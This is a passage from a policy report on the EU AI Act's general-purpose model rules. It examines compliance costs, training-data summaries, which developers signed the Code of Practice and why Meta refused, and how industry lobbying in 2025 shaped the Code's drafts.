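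Copying METR's template unchanged would not be enough to comply. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, and METR says it does not believe its template is one. METR also has not promised that the template fully complies with the Code.

The savings are also limited to drafting. One suggested safeguard in the August 2025 METR version is to verify that testers attacking a model for thousands of hours cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of the model's protections. A company can copy that sentence into its framework in seconds, but if it took "thousands" to mean 3,000, the testing would occupy nearly two people full-time for a year.

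If the template saves a newcomer two months' work by one researcher and one lawyer, it saves about €104,000 at the salaries in the earlier cost illustration, or 0.5% of the €20.2 million in the high case. An established developer would save less because it already has a framework. The template probably matters most to a company that has just crossed the compute threshold and has only weeks to confirm its first framework. METR has also written a simpler example for developers further behind, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with low-cost tests.

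### Training-data summaries

The duty to publish a training-data summary is the best one for checking what companies have done, because it is new and every summary has to be public. For most of the first year, large developers did very little about it. The think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models since August 2025 without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions of their data in the models' documentation.

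In July 2026, the blogger Maynard counted 11 models from seven providers with a summary that used the Commission's template. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and 80 by 2 December.

The dates on the documents fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, although a version must have existed earlier because Maynard had already counted it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), labelled version 1, followed on 30 July, months after that model's release. By contrast, OpenAI finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day before the model went on sale, and Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus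 5 to the day of release.

Companies thus seem to have waited for the threat of fines, so a survey of compliance costs in early 2026 would have missed much of this work. Once they started, they could produce summaries in quick succession. OpenAI reused the same sentences in several of them and changed the model's name.

The table shows the position on 2 December 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

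| Developer | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | C+ | C+ |

The lab had not yet graded 12 of Microsoft's summaries and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its count of missing summaries is preliminary and may be too high. Google, for example, publishes one document for a whole family of models, which the rules allow if the content would be identical for each model. The lab doubts this, because training can differ considerably between models in a family. Meta has not signed the Code, but the Act still requires it to publish summaries, and its grades are similar to those of signatories.

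Microsoft's total includes Phi-1, a small model from 2023 that took four days to train on eight processors. That is less than a hundredth of the computing in the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, so Phi-1 probably does not need a summary. Even if it did, Microsoft would have had until August 2027 to publish it. Microsoft presumably does not find summaries very expensive if it writes them for models like this.

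Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a typical summary from a frontier developer, runs to eight pages, including a title page. It names the company's crawler and Common Crawl, the public web archive, and states that the crawler collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. It also discloses that some of the training text came from physical texts Anthropic had acquired.

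The template calls for the most relevant domains, but Anthropic describes types of website, such as maths sites and technical documentation, and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net, as most of the internet does. The template also calls for the AI models that produced any synthetic data, and Anthropic gives kinds of model, such as "large language models". AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness, with particularly low transparency marks for the parts on public and private datasets.

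OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is more specific about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources. Some of its other answers are harder to interpret. When the form asks whether the company has commercial licences from copyright holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no. It also gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its web data collection, more than two years before OpenAI existed, without explaining where the older data came from.

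The AI Accountability Lab found similar gaps elsewhere. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which of its dated versions they had used, so copyright holders could not check whether their pages were in the version used. Mistral did not name its crawlers. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take steps to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Many summaries were hard to find, and the lab came across some only by accident. It concluded that most providers were treating the duty as a formality.

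Small developers with open data got the best grades. The French company Pleias, for example, received an A+ in both categories. The largest companies have more reason to withhold details, so their low grades are weak evidence of how many hours the template takes to fill in.

California also has a law on training data disclosure. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to it with similarly general descriptions. They could reuse some of that text for Europe. They left out the domain list, which would have needed new work because California's request for a "high-level summary" does not obviously require one.

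### Staff, hours and securities filings

The OpenAI and Anthropic publications discussed here contain no figures for staff hours, team sizes or budgets for the EU rules, so they show what the companies produced but not how long it took. The Model Reports would reveal more, because they describe how testers carried out each evaluation, but companies submit them to the AI Office in confidence. Document length is also a poor measure of effort, since a 300-page Model Report could be mostly computer output and a two-page risk assessment might take a team a month.

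OpenAI's framework lists the people who can propose changes, including a head of preparedness, a head of safety systems, a chief information security officer, a chief compliance officer and a general counsel. A company with these posts can divide the new work among existing departments. The list does not show whether OpenAI created any of the posts because of the Act, and most large technology companies need a security chief and a general counsel anyway.

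The cost of outside testing is equally hard to estimate from public information. Anthropic says it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, but does not say how many days they spent or who paid. The first two are government bodies, so taxpayers presumably bear part of the cost. A developer that already works with these bodies may need few additional contracts if they also count as qualified independent evaluators under the Code. Otherwise, it has to find other evaluators, and its earlier cooperation will save it less.

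Companies can be sued for misleading investors in securities filings, which might make these filings a better source. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the filing has more than 90 pages on risks to the business. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that one of Anthropic's warnings is that stricter rules in the US and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster.

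Lawyers write such warnings to protect the company if something later goes wrong, so they include risks that may never happen. This warning also covers Western regulation in general, so it is poor evidence about the EU's model rules. Once Anthropic is a public company, it will have to publish regular accounts, but these may not help much either, because they would normally list a model tester's salary under research and a compliance lawyer's under administration, with no separate line for the AI Act.

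## Which companies signed the Code, and why Meta refused

Companies have published almost nothing about what the rules cost them, but every provider had to decide whether to sign the Code of Practice. Because signing is voluntary, the decision is indirect evidence of how a company judged the work involved. A company that refuses must still meet the Act's requirements, so the decision is evidence only of how it compared two ways of complying.

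The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission asked providers with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. That gave them about three weeks to decide, but they knew roughly what to expect because the drafters had published three earlier versions.

### Who signed

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Commission's list later grew to 28, plus Grok developer xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the list had shrunk to 21 plus xAI, and it was unchanged in September.

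| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Full signatories, large model developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Full signatories, others | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| On the list of 28 but no longer there | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
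| Never on these lists | Meta, Apple, Nvidia, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |

AI Studio Delta is the only newcomer on the shorter list. The eight companies no longer listed are all small, and the Commission's page gives no reason for their departure. They may have found the Code too much work. But the Commission also lets "potential future" providers sign, so some of the eight may never have had a general-purpose model. A company that only builds products on other people's models would gain nothing by signing.

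It is also hard to learn much from the small companies that stayed. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. If they sign it, the Commission expects them to name the models they will apply it to. The public list does not show which of these providers signed the chapter, so a small company on the list may have committed itself only to the documentation and copyright work.

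The absence of Chinese developers is also hard to interpret. They may have studied the Code and rejected it, or given it little attention. Meta's refusal is more informative because the company explained it publicly.

### Signing and not signing compared

The European Commission (2025) described the two routes in its answers to companies' questions. The table combines these answers with the rules on fines and the forum for signatories.

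| | Company that signs | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to show | That it follows the Code | That its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Main subject of supervision | Whether it keeps its commitments | Whether its chosen measures are adequate |
| Requests for information or access to a model | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Measures still incomplete just after signing | AI Office assumes good faith and offers to help | No such promise |
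| Fines | Commission takes the commitments into account | No commitments to take into account |
| Contact with the AI Office | Can join the Signatory Taskforce | Deals with the office on its own |
| Freedom to choose methods | Limited by the Code | Any adequate method |

The promise of good faith matters most for work that takes a long time. The Commission gives the example of cybersecurity, since a company cannot rebuild its defences in the three weeks between the Code's publication and the start of the duties. During the first year, however, the promise gave signatories only a small advantage, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls that supervision in that period was "very cooperative". Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that by late August 2026,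 the AI Office expected providers to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

The Signatory Taskforce is a forum chaired by the AI Office. Most signatories have joined it, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can comment on draft guidance and hear what the regulator expects, which is useful because many of the Code's requirements depend on the meaning of words such as "appropriate". The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

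A company that does not sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. If a researcher and a lawyer spent three months on one, it would cost about €156,000 at the salaries in the earlier cost illustration, or about 6% of the €2.7 million in the low case for a frontier model. The paperwork is therefore unlikely to determine whether a large developer signs. Extra requests could cost more, especially if the AI Office wants to test a model itself and engineers have to set up access.

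The gap analysis also makes the Code less voluntary, because a company that rejects it may still have to go through each measure and justify any differences. But the company keeps the right to argue that a measure is unnecessary, which signatories have largely given up.

A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefits for the others. It can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign the new version.

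### Meta's objections

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication. In a LinkedIn post, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". As Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported, Kaplan made three claims:

- The Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers.
- Some of its measures go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
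- This over-reach will hold back frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that want to build on them.

Kaplan did not name a chapter, commitment or measure, or estimate hours, money or delay. To support his position, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked for a pause, as TipRanks reported.

The claim about scope is the easiest to check. Officially, the Code helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted by Paul, Weiss. But the Act leaves room for the Code to cover more. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, Article 56 requires the Code to cover "at least" the obligations for general-purpose models.

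Kaplan was right to the extent that the Code contains measures the articles do not mention. Article 55 has no rule about independent outside evaluators, reports every six months or free access for researchers after release. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but not a complaints procedure.

But most of these measures are specific ways of meeting the Act's general requirements. A provider that must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks has to use some method, and updating the assessment when the model changes is part of that duty. Free access for outside researchers better supports Meta's objection, because a company could assess its risks properly without it. A few measures may go beyond the Act, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration for the Code as a whole.

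Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty has more merit. The safety chapter leaves much of the required effort undefined, and signing brings no legal presumption of compliance. A company that signs takes on detailed commitments but could still, in principle, be found to have broken the Act.

Refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, however, because the Act's own safety requirements are also ambiguous (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, 2025). Meta still has to interpret them, and it has less official guidance if it ignores the Code. Its refusal makes more sense if Meta objected to being held to a second text, because a company that signs may have to defend itself for missing a measure in the Code even if it believes the Act did not require it.

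The Commission replied that the Code was voluntary but would be the benchmark for showing compliance, according to MLex (2025). Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, would have to prove compliance in another way and could expect closer inspection. Meta's complaint had been general, and the reply did not address whether any particular measure exceeds the Act.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code's three chapters, even though the Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual ones. If Meta had objected only to the copyright rules, for example, it could have signed the other two chapters. Either it had problems with every chapter or it wanted to oppose the Code as a whole. The second explanation fits the post better, since most of it is about Europe's direction rather than the Code's text.

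Meta may also have had a reason that Kaplan did not mention. It had released the parameters of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a developer has much less control over a model that runs on other people's computers. The Code makes some allowance for published parameters, but its duties to monitor a model after release are easier to meet for a company that runs the model itself.

### Meta's position since then

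Meta had still not signed the Code when enforcement began. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, August 2026) called Meta the notable exception among leading Western laboratories, most of which had signed.

A week earlier, on 28 July, Meta announced that it was signing a different Code of Practice, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Some headlines could have given the impression that it was signing the code for models. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), the company's head of European public policy linked the decision to labelling work that Meta had begun in February 2024. The labelling code covers Article 50 of the Act, which applies to AI systems and the people who use them. As PPC Land (2026) explains, a company can accept this code and reject the one for models without contradicting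 itself.

Meta may have made both decisions for the same reason. Under the labelling rules, authorities in different member states each assess a company that uses its own methods, so signing a common code saves it from making the same argument many times. Only the AI Office supervises the model rules, so Meta can make its case once, which makes refusing that code less of a burden. This is a guess about Meta's motives, but it would explain why a company that distrusts such codes signed one.

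Meta continues to bring new AI products to Europe. According to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU launch of its Muse agent.

Meta could be fined up to 3% of its annual revenue if its own approach turns out to be inadequate. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, or about $225 billion a year at that rate, so the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion. Nobody knows how likely such a fine is, but Meta evidently thinks that the risk is small enough to accept or that it can satisfy the AI Office without the Code.

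### xAI's partial signature

xAI made the opposite choice from the one a company would make if it only wanted to save staff time. It signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is by far the most demanding, and refused the two lighter ones.

In its statement, xAI said it "supports AI safety". It called the requirements in the other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, as The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. Like Meta, xAI did not specify which measures it meant.

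In the earlier cost illustration, the safety work cost at least 50 times as much as the ordinary documentation and copyright duties. xAI's objection therefore probably has little to do with staffing. The Copyright chapter limits what a company's crawlers may collect, and a promise to respect those limits could affect the quality of a model or help a copyright holder in court, neither of which would appear in a compliance budget.

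xAI also had a draft safety framework months before the final Code came out, and the Act would have required most of the safety work anyway, so signing the chapter added less than its length suggests.

For documentation and copyright, xAI now has to show the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

### Reservations among the companies that signed

Google signed reluctantly. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final Code was better than the early drafts but still risked slowing AI in Europe. It was worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

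These concerns are more specific than Meta's, though Google did not name any measures either. The worry about approvals is the hardest to match to the final text, because the AI Office does not approve models before release. Google may have meant the testing and internal sign-off that must happen first. The worry about trade secrets is more understandable, because a Model Report contains much that a competitor would like to know, and the company has to trust the AI Office to keep it confidential.

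Google apparently thought it could deal with these problems better as a signatory. It promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. A year later, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) presented Google's decision to sign the labelling code as building on its earlier signature.

OpenAI was much more supportive of the Code. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented it as a continuation of the company's existing safety work. OpenAI mainly asked that compliance be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses, and did not ask for less work for itself.

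OpenAI used the same announcement to launch a European sales and investment campaign. It offered to work with governments on data centres, education and funds for start-ups, and described the Code as a "springboard". It also said EU countries were among its largest markets. A company that wants contracts from European governments has a good reason to sign the Code, even if the compliance work is expensive.

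Anthropic gave a similar account and also supported the rules on principle, because it wanted all frontier developers to document how they handle risks. But it wanted the rules to stay flexible, since the industry was still working out how to assess the systemic risks the Code covers. Anthropic had revised its own policy several times after trying it in practice.

Meta made a similar point about uncertainty but took it as a reason not to sign, whereas Anthropic thought the Code should be interpreted flexibly because the methods are unsettled.

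Microsoft seems to have leaned towards signing before it had studied the final text. On the day Meta refused to sign, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but still needed "to read the documents", in an interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He said Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. A detailed estimate of the workload can hardly have been the deciding factor at that point.

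### What a signature can reveal about cost

A company's decision on whether to sign the Code is little evidence of how expensive the rules are, because it depends on the difference in cost between the Code and other ways of complying. Suppose complying through the Code would cost a company €20 million and complying another way would cost €21 million. The company would sign, although €20 million is a considerable burden. If the Code cost €3 million and the alternative €2 million, the company might refuse, although it could easily afford either.

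Signing affects enforcement as well as compliance work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and continued to operate, but the accusation is partly fair, because some companies will sign a code they consider too burdensome if the regulator promises to look more closely at everyone who stays out.

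The burden also depends on a company's size. The high case in the earlier illustration, €20.2 million, is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns €20 billion and 10% for one that earns €200 million. Large companies may therefore tolerate expensive rules, and may even benefit if the rules discourage new competitors. This possibility applies mainly to the safety chapter, and only where a rival is close to the frontier.

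Companies can leave the Code at any time, so signing in 2025 was partly a way to keep their options open, and the signatures are weaker evidence of a light burden than a binding commitment would be. It is more significant that all six large developers were still signatories in September 2026, after a year of experience and after the Commission had gained the power to fine them. Apparently they had not found the Code burdensome enough to make leaving worth the trouble. This does not prove that they were satisfied with it, because withdrawing would have attracted attention at a bad moment.

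Signing the Code does not reliably show that a company has done all the required work. In the AI Accountability Lab's preliminary count, six models from Anthropic, which signed, seemed to lack a training-data summary, the requirement that outsiders can check most easily. No Meta models seemed to lack one, though Meta had fewer models to document.

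## The 2025 campaign to pause the Act and the evidence it offered

Companies said most about the burden while they were trying to change the rules. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they commented on three drafts of the Code of Practice, lobbied national governments, and in some cases asked the EU to postpone the duties. They know their own costs better than any outsider, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Their statements are most useful where readers can check them against the text the companies were complaining about.

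### From the first draft to the final Code

The independent experts who wrote the Code released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The November draft drew 354 responses and the December draft 336.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 17 (then called measures) | 19 | 16 | 10 |
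| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" expert testing | Only for some risks | Required, with fewer ways out | Required, with two exceptions |
| Targets for staff time | No | Yes | No | No |

The Code shrank less than the drop in its number of commitments suggests. For example, the December draft had separate commitments for analysing risks and for collecting evidence about them, and the final Code puts both under one heading. But the Code did lose some substance. Whistleblower protection had its own commitment in December, while in the final text, not retaliating against whistleblowers is only one of several signs of a "healthy risk culture".

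The staff-time targets are the closest any version of the Code came to specifying the size of the burden. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) suggested that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. A company with 1,000 researchers would have needed the equivalent of 100 people, or €42.5 million a year at the salaries in the earlier cost illustration. That is more than twice the €20.2 million in the illustration's high case, although a company already doing such research would have had less to add.

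Another target was for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. For the most serious risks, engineers were to spend 75% as many hours on it as on the company's largest non-safety project. It is unclear whether that meant all the project's hours or only the comparable part, and the difference could have been dozens of engineers. The drafters called the targets preliminary, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped them all.

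*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) called for independent testing before release but left open when it was appropriate and who should do it. Providers replied that there were too few evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of pre-approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. In December, the drafters limited the requirement to providers that could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess the risk themselves.

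The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is stricter than the December wording, under which a company catching up with its competitors might have skipped outside testing by comparing its model to theirs. A company can still skip the testing if its model resembles a safe one, but it must know the safe model well, and companies normally know only their own models that well.

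Reporting mostly became lighter. In November, the drafters wanted companies to publish their Frameworks and model reports, with redactions, and to tell the AI Office about near misses as well as serious incidents. Under the final Code, companies publish summaries, and only where these help assess or reduce the risks. A near miss no longer needs a report of its own, but it can still oblige a company to review its Framework or update a Model Report. The drafters had also proposed a check of the Framework every six months, but the final Code sets it at every 12.

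Other critics thought the drafters had conceded too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the March draft "considerably diluted", though it welcomed the stricter wording on outside assessment. It also observed that the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the Code might merely legitimise those practices. If they were right, the Code would have added little work for the leading developers, which is hard to reconcile with what those developers were telling governments at the time.

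### What Microsoft and Google told German politicians

Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to the federal government and parliament. Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which had to judge whether the Code was adequate, so companies had reason to lobby its ministries.

A register entry by Microsoft's German subsidiary, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), lists two papers on the Code that went to the economics ministry. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* is dated 10 February 2025 in the register, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* followed on 8 April. Google's German subsidiary sent members of the Bundestag a one-page paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, on 17 February, according to its entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards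 für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

| Requirement the companies objected to | Who objected | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for engineers' hours | Microsoft, February | Dropped |
| Checking the Framework every six months | Microsoft, February | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to |
| Assessing each model's likely risks within four weeks of notification | Microsoft, April | Dropped, though the Framework is due by then |
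| Reporting near misses | Microsoft, April | Dropped, though they can trigger a review |
| Set qualifications for testers, such as a PhD | Microsoft, April | Kept as examples, with alternatives |
| Compulsory outside evaluation | Google, February; Microsoft, April | Kept, with two exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk | Microsoft, April | Kept |
| Stating the computing power needed to run the model | Microsoft, February and April | Kept |

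Microsoft got much of what it wanted on paperwork but little on testing. The table doesn't establish that its lobbying caused the changes, because hundreds of others also commented. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting from early on. Safety advocates also lobbied, including the Future of Life Institute, which declared in the same German register that it wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The final text is closer to its position on that point than to Microsoft's.

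Some of Microsoft's objections are sound. Notification can come months before training ends, so an assessment four weeks after notification would have described a model that did not exist yet. Microsoft was also right to object to the hourly targets, because a company that automated half of its testing would have scored worse for doing the same work with fewer people.

The dispute over outside evaluation is harder to settle. Microsoft pointed out that the Act's preamble mentions both internal and external testing, and concluded that providers could choose between them. The drafters read the same passage as allowing them to specify when external testing was appropriate. Microsoft also argued that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for judging them. That was a fair description of the field in April 2025, and the final Code has an exception for companies that search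 early and find no qualified evaluator. But a voluntary rule would have given evaluators less reason to enter the field, so the shortage isn't a strong argument for leaving the choice to companies permanently.

Google's paper is less reliable. It objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments at every step of development, but the draft at the time required outside assessment before release only for some risks, and let a company proceed without it if no qualified assessor was available. Members of parliament who read only Google's paper would have overestimated how much testing the drafters had proposed.

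### The call for a two-year pause

By the summer of 2025 the Code was overdue, and the campaign shifted its focus from the Code's content to the Act's timing. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reported that on 1 July a group of technology executives, founders and investors called for the Act to be paused until the law was clearer. The group quoted Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had argued that continuing under these conditions could cause Europe to fall behind.

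A better-known letter followed two days later. Its signatories belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 companies, according to Silicon Canals. They asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop". In a passage quoted by Out-Law News, they said it should cover both the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in August 2025.

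Press reports gave different numbers of signatories, from 44 to about 50. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 names: 46 companies and four associations or initiatives. Some reports named Siemens, but the company on the list is Siemens Energy, a separate business.

Very few of the 46 companies develop general-purpose models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs do, and they are the only two that were also signatories of the Code in September 2026. ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, may count as well. Most of the others use AI or build products with it. They include Airbus, Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. An airline that screens job applicants with software has good reason to worry about the high-risk rules, but it doesn't have to write a Model Report. The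 rules for models may help it, because they entitle companies that build on a model to documentation from its developer.

The letter is therefore decent evidence that large European companies found the Act as a whole confusing. It offers evidence about the cost of the model rules from only two or three firms, and Mistral's behaviour is mixed evidence. It signed the letter on 3 July and had announced by the end of the month that it would sign the Code, as Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) mentions. Perhaps Mistral was mainly worried about timing, or wanted a pause but preferred to be on good terms with the regulator if it didn't get one.

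Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported that several of the largest model developers, including Google, had also asked for a grace period to comply with the Code.

The US government was also hostile to EU regulation. Vice President JD Vance had attacked it as "excessive" in February, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. His remark was too general to show how much work the rules cause. Washington also had a commercial interest in lighter rules, because most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American.

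### Claims about cost, staff and time

Trade associations joined in at several points. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* covers a joint letter that twelve of them wrote about the March draft. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, collected reactions to the final text from two technology trade groups, CCIA Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) and the non-profit appliedAI Institute also gave their views.

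| Who | Claim about cost or staff | Claim about time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Half-yearly assessments would divert safety engineers and researchers to redundant documents | None |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Compulsory outside tests would use up limited risk-management resources | The four-week assessment would come before training ends |
| Google, February 2025 | Unnecessary burdens and new bureaucracy | None |
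| appliedAI Institute, on the March draft | The safety section needs significant institutional and financial resources | None |
| Twelve associations, on the March draft | Reporting duties are too cumbersome | None |
| Chief executives, 3 July 2025 | Rules are unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex | Two more years |
| CCIA Europe, on the final Code | Signatories carry a heavier burden than other companies | More time, length not given |
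| ITI, on the final Code | None | "Sufficient time", length not given |
| Bitkom, on the final Code | Testing duties are broad and vague, with too much bureaucracy | None |
| Google, on signing | None | Some steps "slow approvals", length not given |

None of these claims includes a number of hours, employees or euros. The only figure is the two years requested, which is not an estimate of how long the work would take. The German AI Association, one of the bodies on the letter's list, published cost figures in 2025, but they were for high-risk products.

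Companies may have had innocent reasons for this silence. In early 2025 nobody had complied with the Code yet, and a company that revealed how many people test its models would also reveal it to competitors. Still, a developer that expected to hire 200 people because of the Code would probably have told a ministry it was trying to persuade. I read the silence as weak evidence that large companies could bear the direct costs.

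Microsoft's complaint about diverted staff deserves more attention than the general ones, because good safety researchers are scarce and more money doesn't immediately produce more of them. But its seriousness depends on how much staff time is diverted. If a company has 20 people testing its models, and each half-yearly assessment occupies four of them for two weeks, the assessments take 16 person-weeks a year out of roughly 920, or less than 2%. If each assessment took ten of them two months, the loss would be serious. Microsoft could have said in its papers which case was closer to the truth, but it didn't.

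The appliedAI Institute asked the AI Office to assess the continuing cost of compliance. An official assessment would have been more useful than all the statements in the table.

### How late the Code was

The campaign's most concrete complaint was about timing. The drafters had expected to finish the Code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. It appeared on 10 July, 23 days before they began, and the Commission's guidelines on who was covered followed on 18 July.

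Those 23 days contained 16 business days, fewer than the 20 in the Code's example for one set of evaluations. A developer that waited for the final text could not have followed that example and still released a new flagship model on the first day the new duties applied.

The delay was probably less harmful than that comparison suggests. Developers had been reading drafts for eight months, and a group of members of the European Parliament said that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft in advance. Models already on the market had two more years to comply. The delay most affected companies planning a release in August or September 2025 and smaller developers that could not afford to prepare for rules that might still change. For example, a company that began building a system in January to track engineers' hours would have found in March that it no longer needed one.

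### The Commission's refusal

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready. On 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out a pause for the model rules. He said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

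Regnier acknowledged that companies might not have to apply the Code until the end of 2025, but argued that this was still well before enforcement. The first year without fines considerably weakens the case for a pause, because it gave companies one of the two penalty-free years they had asked for without changing the law.

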